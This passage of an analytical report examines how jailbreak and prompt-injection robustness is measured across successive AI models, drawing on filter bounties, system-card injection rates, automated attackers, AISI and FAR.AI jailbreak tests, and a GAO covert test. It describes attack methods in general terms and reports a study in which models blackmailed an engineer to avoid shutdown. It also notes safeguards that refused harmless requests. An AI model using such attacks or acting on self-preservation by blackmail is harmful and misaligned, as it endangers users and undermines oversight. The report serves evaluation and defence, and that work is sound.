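A repair can also fit a test too closely when there is no outside attacker. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied misbehaviour by the model itself. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models could protect themselves or pursue a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

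The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well. With almost three times as much training data, it fell to about 1%, so the problem seemed almost solved when judged by this test alone.

Separate automated audits of a wider range of situations did not show a matching improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training on cases like the test had made the test less useful for detecting misbehaviour more broadly.

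A different set of examples worked better. In these, Claude gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the AI was no longer the one tempted to misbehave. This training matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did best on the wider audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles better, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

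The experiment is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks and prompt injections, because nobody tried to get around the new training. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a problem is sensible when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. They warn that their wider audits still cover a limited range of situations.

### Fine-tuning can undo a repair

A repair that passes all these tests may still disappear when someone trains the model further. Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it on new examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which fine-tuning weakened safety training even when all the new examples were harmless. Screening the examples for harmful content therefore doesn't prevent this.

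Researchers have proposed several explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the model's parameters, so that a modest change can disrupt it. The model may also tend to revert to what it learned in its original training, which used much more text. The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work in which researchers made a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless examples, chosen because they produced internal activity similar to that produced by harmful ones.

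Image generators have this problem too. *SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether their safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning. Losing that training violates the retention condition in Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorems. A developer's tests of its own model therefore can't show that a customer's fine-tuned version is equally safe, so the customer has to repeat the tests.

Some repairs survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The improvement lasted, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful, so this was a mild test. Anthropic separately used AI agents to find fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, but did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning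 on other tasks.

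## Developers' own measurements of successive versions

Developers test their models before each release, so they have records of how well successive versions resist attack. Anthropic has published detailed figures on jailbreaks and prompt injection. These figures also show how easy it is to misread such a series, because the tests change almost as often as the models.

### Anthropic's jailbreak filters

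*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing the kinds of content to allow and to block, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them.

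They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten harmful questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a possible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show this, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text to the user after the filter had flagged it.

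The prototype refused so many requests that the researchers trained new filters, which refused far fewer. The new filters were aimed at chemical weapons and tested automatically. With them, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. In real traffic the filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and they increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Both systems did well in their tests, but the system that people spent thousands of hours attacking was the prototype, and only the later filters were practical to deploy.

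In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. Four people got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of the original design and compares it with three newer ones. Attackers had learned to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which couldn't see the question, let it through. The exchange filter counters this by reading the answer together with the question. The two-stage filter saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap model and passing only suspicious ones to a better model. The production filter screens with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation, because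 the guarded model already computes that activity.

In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight harmful questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of which universal | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
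| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in security is harder to judge because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the production filter were no better than the original, testers would still have found at most one high-risk jailbreak about 15% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are more secure is stronger. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts against them, and a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time if all the designs were equally secure.

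Those calculations assume that the attempts were alike, but they were not. The researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage filter, and the filters guarded three different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model mattered little. The number of jailbreaks per attempt also depends on how testers work. Testers made about 114 attempts an hour against the production filter, so many of those attempts were probably small variations on the same idea. Trying more small variations lowers the rate even if the filter is no better.

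The time needed to find a jailbreak is closer to what an attacker cares about. Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of the original design, and the one against the exchange filter took 100. The only high-risk jailbreak of the production filter took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum time for any of the four. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the filters are equally strong.

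Cunningham and colleagues compare the production filter's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. But in the newer tests, the original design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new design, such as different settings.

The bounty programme's paid testers found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage filter in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the programme later found some with the help of automated tools. This weakens any claim based on hours of human effort. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak of the production filter would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. That estimate applies to people who work as those testers did. An automated tool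 can run unattended, and once it has been built, the next attack may take very little human time.

A bounty with fewer attempts is even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by alphasignalai in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 had produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal ones by 5 June 2026. At the rate in the table, even the original design would have had a more than 50% chance of getting through 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak.

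### Prompt injection in Anthropic's system cards

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that includes the model's safety tests. Since Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the cards have reported how often attackers hijack an agent that writes code, browses the web or operates a computer through its screen.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic separately reported a 1% success rate for adaptive attackers against the model's browser agent, in a post that OwnYourAI reproduces. The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't show that browsing was safer than other uses.

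Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

By June, Anthropic was using a new benchmark for part of its testing, and the later Gray Swan results are based on at most 15 attempts instead of 100. The difference between a 2026 figure and the 63% for Opus 4.5 therefore does not measure progress.

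Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains the clearest comparisons. The table combines its results with earlier figures from The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). The Gray Swan rows give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the other rows give the share of all attempts that succeed. All the September figures are for models without special protection against prompt injection.

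| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | – | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Coding, June | 2.09% | 0.41% | – | – |
| Coding, September, older attacker | – | 9.70% | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | – | 86.87% | 90.93% | 56.87% |
| Computer use, September | – | 2.50% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
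| Browser, September | – | 6.04% | 2.09% | 2.64% |

Figures in the same row come from the same or nearly the same test, while differences within a column mostly reflect changes in the test. Fable 5's and Opus 5's rates on the Gray Swan benchmark both more than doubled between July and September. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had started testing with its misuse filters on, which send some requests to an older model. Anthropic also stopped reporting results for some earlier models because attackers had targeted them in the competitions that supplied the attacks, which would have made them look unfairly weak. This was a sensible reason to drop them, but it made new models harder to compare with earlier ones.

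In the September row, Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5, with 1.0% against 6.5%. This is good evidence of progress against known attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked on many models, and nobody rewrote them for Fable 5.1.

In the coding tests, the reported success rate for hijacking rose from zero on Opus 4.6 to about 90% on Opus 5, five months later, mostly because the attacker improved. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then runs it unchanged on the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the September card, it also built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68% with the original version and 90.93% with the stronger one, using the same scenarios and number of attempts.

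The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 looked more than three times as hard to hijack as Fable 5.1 against the older Shade, but clearly easier against the new one. Anthropic considers the new attacker much more powerful than real attackers, who don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. It will still use the new attacker in its main coding test from now on, which is to its credit, since the results look so much worse.

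Fable 5's coding rate rose from 0.41% in June to 9.70% in September, and this time the main cause was probably one of Anthropic's safeguards. When the filter against hacking misuse flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. In the September test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests to Fable 5 that got a valid response. The safeguard may not explain the whole increase, because Opus 4.8 had scored only 2.09% in June.

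With the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through requests that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The hacking filter, which was meant to stop users from misusing the model, had made it easier for strangers to attack those users. The gap between the two models may be smaller than these results suggest, because the attacks that set off the filter may also be the most effective ones. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

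Anthropic's prompt injection probes are an added protection that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5. But at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in all 40 for Opus 5.

The computer-use results are the best hint of progress over a longer period. The February percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to successful attacks in 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. The September test also had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and the attacker succeeded at least once in one scenario for Opus 5 and two for Fable 5.1. If the scenarios were the same and the attacker was at least as good, this was a large improvement. But the coding results suggest that a stronger attacker could raise these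 numbers too.

For browsing, The Decoder reported in July that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios, and suggested that the model might have solved the problem. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 110 environments, with ten attempts at each. Attackers hijacked it in seven environments when its special protections were off, and in none when they were on. Users always have at least some of these protections, so the second result is closer to what they experience. But the attacks came from testing Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models or their protections. Even for attacks like these, no successes in 110 environments is consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 3% of environments.

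Anthropic later released Opus 5.5 and, in November, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

### Google and OpenAI

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests old, current and upcoming versions of Gemini with automated attackers that adapt to the model. This is a good way to track security across versions, because each improved attacker can be run against old models as well as new ones.

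Later tests by others show that the problem remained. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker eventually hijacked an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every task. In Anthropic's September card, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, the lowest of any model not made by Anthropic. These two results can't be used to measure how much Gemini improved, because the first attacker adapted to its target and had up to 800 attempts, while the second test reused existing attacks.

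OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to harden its Atlas browser agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it prioritizes training against attacks "where the target agents currently fail". eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that one update included training against attacks like the planted resignation email.

If the updated agent ignores that email, this supports only the claim that it resists the attack used in the retest. A better measure would be to retrain the attacker against each new version with the same budget and report how often it succeeds, as the MART researchers did for four rounds. OpenAI is well placed to do this, but its announcement gave no success rates.

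A few months later, OpenAI's own prompt injection score fell between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The fall shows that continuous hardening doesn't necessarily carry over to the next model. The test covered the models rather than Atlas, so it doesn't show that the browser got worse.

### What developers can see, and what they can leave out

Developers have information that outsiders lack, such as what ordinary users ask. Before relying on the production filter, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, so they could count how many ordinary requests it would have refused.

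Developers can also find out which change made a system harder to attack. Two released models usually differ in many ways, so an outsider who finds the newer one harder to attack can't tell why. A developer can run an ablation, which means removing or altering one part and repeating the test. Cunningham and colleagues ran ablations on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attacks had never appeared in the filters' training data. They found, for example, that the probe worked best when it read activity from every layer of the guarded model. Similarly, only Anthropic could tell that the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 had all gone through an older model.

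With the same access, a developer can easily produce flattering results without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer builds 20 filters that each let through 5% of attacks, tests each on 200 attacks and releases the one with the best score. On those attacks, that filter will typically have let through only about 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they combined pairs of filters and used results on the test set to choose how much weight to give each filter. This mattered little for their best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. The usual remedy is a final test on attacks that the developer did not use to make any of these choices.

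Which results a developer emphasizes also matters. The summary at the front of the Fable 5.1 card describes the model as Anthropic's most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, while the 56.87% success rate in coding appears more than 80 pages later. Anthropic did publish that rate, and it also corrected earlier cards, which had labelled some tests as run with the models' reasoning off when it was on.

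Readers can't correct for failures that a developer never publishes. If one footnote had been left out, the published record of the two-stage filter would show 569,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. A developer may have good reasons to withhold the details of an attack, but it can still disclose that the attack succeeded and roughly how much effort it took.

### What would end Anthropic's release pause?

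These measurements now affect Anthropic's decisions about when to release models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety measures keep pace with development. Anthropic also delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

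Being satisfied is a judgement, which outsiders can check only if Anthropic ties it to a measurement. A lower attack success rate on an existing benchmark would be a poor choice, because the coding results changed so much with a better attacker. A more convincing test would give the same attackers, including automated ones, the same budget against the old and new filters, and show that the new ones take much more effort to break. Anthropic would also have to decide beforehand how much effort is enough. By the earlier calculation, showing that human testers need at least 5,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak would require about 15,000 hours of testing in which they find none, nearly nine times as many as the production filter received.

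A better filter may not be good enough for a more capable model. If it halves the number of successful jailbreaks, but each one gives the attacker three times as much dangerous help, the risk rises by 50%. The standard for filters therefore has to depend on how hard they are to get past and on what the model could do for someone who succeeds.

A developer also has to limit how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because any filter can pass a security test by blocking more. Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5, tuning its safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic again accepted more false alarms for a time, in exchange for a wider margin against jailbreaks.

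Anthropic could let someone else confirm that its filters have met the standard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could examine the failed tests as well as the published ones, and check that Anthropic had not changed the standard after seeing the results.

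## Outside testers' measurements of successive models

Outside testers can attack several companies' models with the same methods, and they have less to gain from a flattering result than a developer does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how those systems' safeguards changed.

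### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

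This is the right kind of evidence for the effort claim, but the factor of 40 comes from only two systems, and the two times measure different work. Testers broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes covers only finding and applying it. The 7 hours includes developing a new attack. If the public attack took three hours to develop, breaking the second system for the first time took only a little more than twice as much work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". Blocking a public attack is still an improvement, but once somebody publishes the new attack, breaking the second system may also take 10 minutes.

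Part of the gap may also be luck. If two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. AISI presents this pair as an example from a much larger set of tests, and striking examples are more likely to involve luck. It names neither system and doesn't say that the same developer made both, so part of the gap may also reflect a difference between companies.

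The testers' growing skill has the opposite effect. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the team develops more sophisticated attacks. The second system probably faced better attackers than the first, so the times probably understate how much harder it was to break. Davies also mentions attacks on well-defended systems that took about five hours, which suggests that the 7-hour result wasn't unusual. Safeguards against biological misuse probably improved a lot, but we can't tell by how much from these two times.

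### Large gaps between systems of the same age

Systems tested at about the same time differ almost as much as those two did. Davies says the latest model from one company might take 30 minutes to jailbreak, and one from another company five hours. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. According to the summary of the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

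Someone could therefore show rapid progress, no progress or a decline by choosing which pairs to compare. AISI similarly warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures.

The gap between types of request exists because developers have put the most work into biology, and some of their filters cover only biology. AISI also thinks a type of request is easier to block if it has few harmless uses, because a strict filter then hinders fewer legitimate users. Coverage can be uneven even within one type, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

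An attacker can easily remove an open-weight model's refusal training and switch off any filters. AISI has seen early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills by removing certain data before training, but it isn't yet clear how well this works in practice.

AISI found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, although they might be expected to understand better what an attacker is trying to do. It took attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, and compared their average success rate on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores account for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A tenfold or fortyfold difference in the time to break a system must therefore come mostly from something other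 than capability. AISI attributes it to the effort that developers put into safeguards.

Greater capability in a model can help an attacker. If the model can read a language or code that its filter can't, the attacker can exchange messages with the model that the filter can't interpret. A developer that upgrades its model but keeps the old filter may make the system easier to break.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

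FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as role-play, appeals to authority and ways of disguising text. Most came from public sources, but the researchers rewrote many of them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. They found that the underlying ideas often still worked when reworded. One would expect this if many fixes satisfy the retest claim but not the variant claim.

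The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

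| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-made combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert-made combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more effectively. The expert hadn't tailored them to any model, so someone who did could probably have found more.

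The prices for Grok and Gemini are the money spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they don't include the attacker's time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, wrongly describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain tested. A jailbreak counted even if it worked in only one domain, and none worked on Grok 4.5 in biology.

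The prices also depend heavily on how they are calculated. By the simple average, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24, which made cyber its cheapest domain. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a sensible attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, counting near-duplicates as less than one discovery each. That method put the cost at $206, making cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which they jailbroke Grok. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

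### How finding nothing gives a price above $14,000

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not divide its spending by the number found. It instead used the rule for a test without successes. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations do. An attacker trying combinations at random would therefore need at least 333 attempts on average to find one that works. Multiplying this by the cost of testing one combination gives the lower bound on the attacker's average cost. A bound of $14,200 implies a cost of about $43 per combination.

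That is much more than FAR.AI seems to have spent on the other two models. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700, or less than $4 for each of the 1,000 combinations. For Gemini, the figure is about $5. The difference is probably due to FAR.AI dropping most combinations after a few requests, while the bound appears to assume that the attacker tests every combination on 103 requests. If testing a combination on Fable 5 cost as much as it did on Grok or Gemini, the bound would be roughly $1,200 to $1,700. The two strongest models would still cost at least 20 times as much to break as Grok, but FAR.AI's claim of a spread of over a hundredfold depends on comparing costs calculated in two different ways.

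The bound is also on the average cost, so even if that average is exactly $14,200, an attacker who spends a tenth of it has about a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. Even if only 3 in 1,000 combinations work, there are about 300,000 working combinations for an attacker to find. The clean result on the expert-made combinations makes that many less likely, because those combinations worked much better than others on the weaker models.

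The bound depends partly on the amount of testing. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 random combinations without success, the bound would have been ten times as high for the same models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound because they faced the same test, though one may be much harder to break than the other.

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded all of them because they need many queries and would have cost too much to run on so many combinations. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. Adaptive attacks had already beaten most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so the bound of $14,200 is a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

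FAR.AI acknowledges this limit and calls the leaderboard a floor. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives a better idea of how hard the strongest models are to break. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to jailbreak the best-defended systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for a leading open-weight model. The figure of weeks suggests further progress, since AISI needed hours for its hardest systems in 2025. However, the two organisations may define success differently, and Gleave is recalling from experience rather than citing a recorded time.

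Gleave worked on this kind of problem for a decade and mostly thought it was unsolvable, but he now believes defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed, extended help with a harmful task. The model would have to understand the request and keep cooperating through a long exchange without any monitor detecting it. Davies, speaking some months earlier, thought developers were still a long way from a solution against dedicated attackers. These views are compatible, because defenders can have the advantage if each new attack takes weeks of skilled work, even though every system still breaks eventually.

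Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied to FAR.AI that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is fair, and it applies equally to the models that did well. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that some jailbreaks make a model's answers much less accurate, but newer research finds that this effect has nearly disappeared in the most capable models. Differences in severity also can't explain why 249 of the 1,500 combinations worked on Gemini and none worked on Fable 5, since both models faced the same requests.

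FAR.AI's counts also don't measure how models treat harmless requests. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and its biology safeguards passed the question to an older model. A fairer comparison would account for such mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index designed to do this. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether models keep refusing under common attack techniques. Models score higher both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The index dates from December 2026, so it is only a starting point for measuring change.

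### Comparing one version with the next

Most results on the leaderboard compare companies, but FAR.AI also tested three earlier models with the same 1,500 combinations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so the comparison doesn't show whether two of the three developers made progress. Security could have doubled or halved between versions without changing the score, because once a model has a perfect score, the test can detect only a large decline.

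In biology, ten of the expert-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found at least as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. The random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

The improvement in biology is probably real. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the ten jailbreaks were independent, the chance that all ten would work only on the older version would be about one in a thousand. But the jailbreaks may not be independent, since several could rely on the same trick and a single fix could have stopped them all. Such a fix would still be useful, but the result would be weaker evidence of a general improvement.

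The count of zero is less reliable than the fall, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a combination that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. Grok 4.5 may still have serious weaknesses in biology that this test can't detect. The same judge scored both versions, so its errors explain the fall only if it missed more successes on the newer version.

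The one other difference between the two tests was the limit on answer length, which was 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Grok 4.3. Longer answers might contain more harmful detail and make Grok 4.5 look worse. The difference probably had little effect, since the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers.

Whether Grok became safer depends on how much weight each domain gets. If a biological attack could do far more damage than other kinds of attack, removing those ten jailbreaks might outweigh a larger number in the other domains. But the newer version may be more dangerous if most real attackers want help with hacking or explosives. Counting the total number of jailbreaks doesn't resolve this, and a developer could choose whichever figure looked better.

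Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no universal jailbreaks in biology but some in every other domain. Gleave suggests that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. The line between harmful and harmless requests is also clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the knowledge needed for weapons has ordinary industrial uses. Progress in biology may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly the other domains will improve.

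Sometimes even a known attack still works on the next version of a model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, publicly available online, worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A basic regression test before release would have caught this. FAR.AI's attacks on the new model required little skill and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

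*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by FAR.AI and its partners, found that the latest GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to write persuasive material on extreme topics such as radicalisation. This was an improvement on earlier versions, but Gemini had become worse. The study measures willingness to comply more than resistance to attack. Together with the results for Grok and DeepSeek, though, it shows that newer models aren't reliably safer.

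### What a crowd of attackers adds

Public competitions recruit thousands of people, who may think of attacks that a small team of specialists would miss. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect how hard they try.

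The latest round ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the models, they would have broken even GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards more than 600 times.

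Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke anything. A developer that hired one of them at random would probably have concluded that its model was secure. If it had hired five, there would have been a 78% chance that at least one had succeeded in the competition. The crowd is valuable mainly because it is likely to include the few people who can break a particular system. The average participant's success rate is much less useful, because a real attacker can copy the best method.

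As with Gray Swan's earlier agent competition, a lower attack success rate in a later round could come from weaker participants or harder tasks rather than stronger models. Including a few old models in every round would help separate these causes. If the success rate on an unchanged model doubled, the attackers or the tasks must have changed, and the organisers could allow for this when judging the new models.

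Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into fixed tests, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Two of these tests measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and Gray Swan has run both on 54 models. With one attempt per request, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time in chemistry and 2.9% in biology. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models came out in November 2026, so these are among the most recent outside measurements. Running the same private test on every release makes versions comparable, at least until the attacks become outdated.

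In these tests, both models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, whereas FAR.AI found that biology was the best-defended domain for Grok and Gemini. The two organisations tested different models with different attacks and requests, and one test's biology questions may be harder to defend against than the other's. A single outside test is therefore weak evidence about which domain a developer should work on next, and even weaker evidence that the work is finished.

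### A covert test by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, covertly tested four AI products in spring 2026. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid or building an explosive. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026), the products were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and investigators needed less than 12 hours for each. GAO tested two of them on each scenario and described the resulting plans as feasible.

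This could still be consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the Claude and GPT models withstood every attack, because GAO needed only one successful plan from each product, while FAR.AI required a method that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. A product can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still help someone who works patiently towards one goal. The grid plans also involved physical attacks, which FAR.AI's five domains may not cover. GAO's published summary labels the products only A to D, so ChatGPT and Claude could both have been in the grid scenario. GAO ran its tests some months before FAR.AI did and may have used older models.

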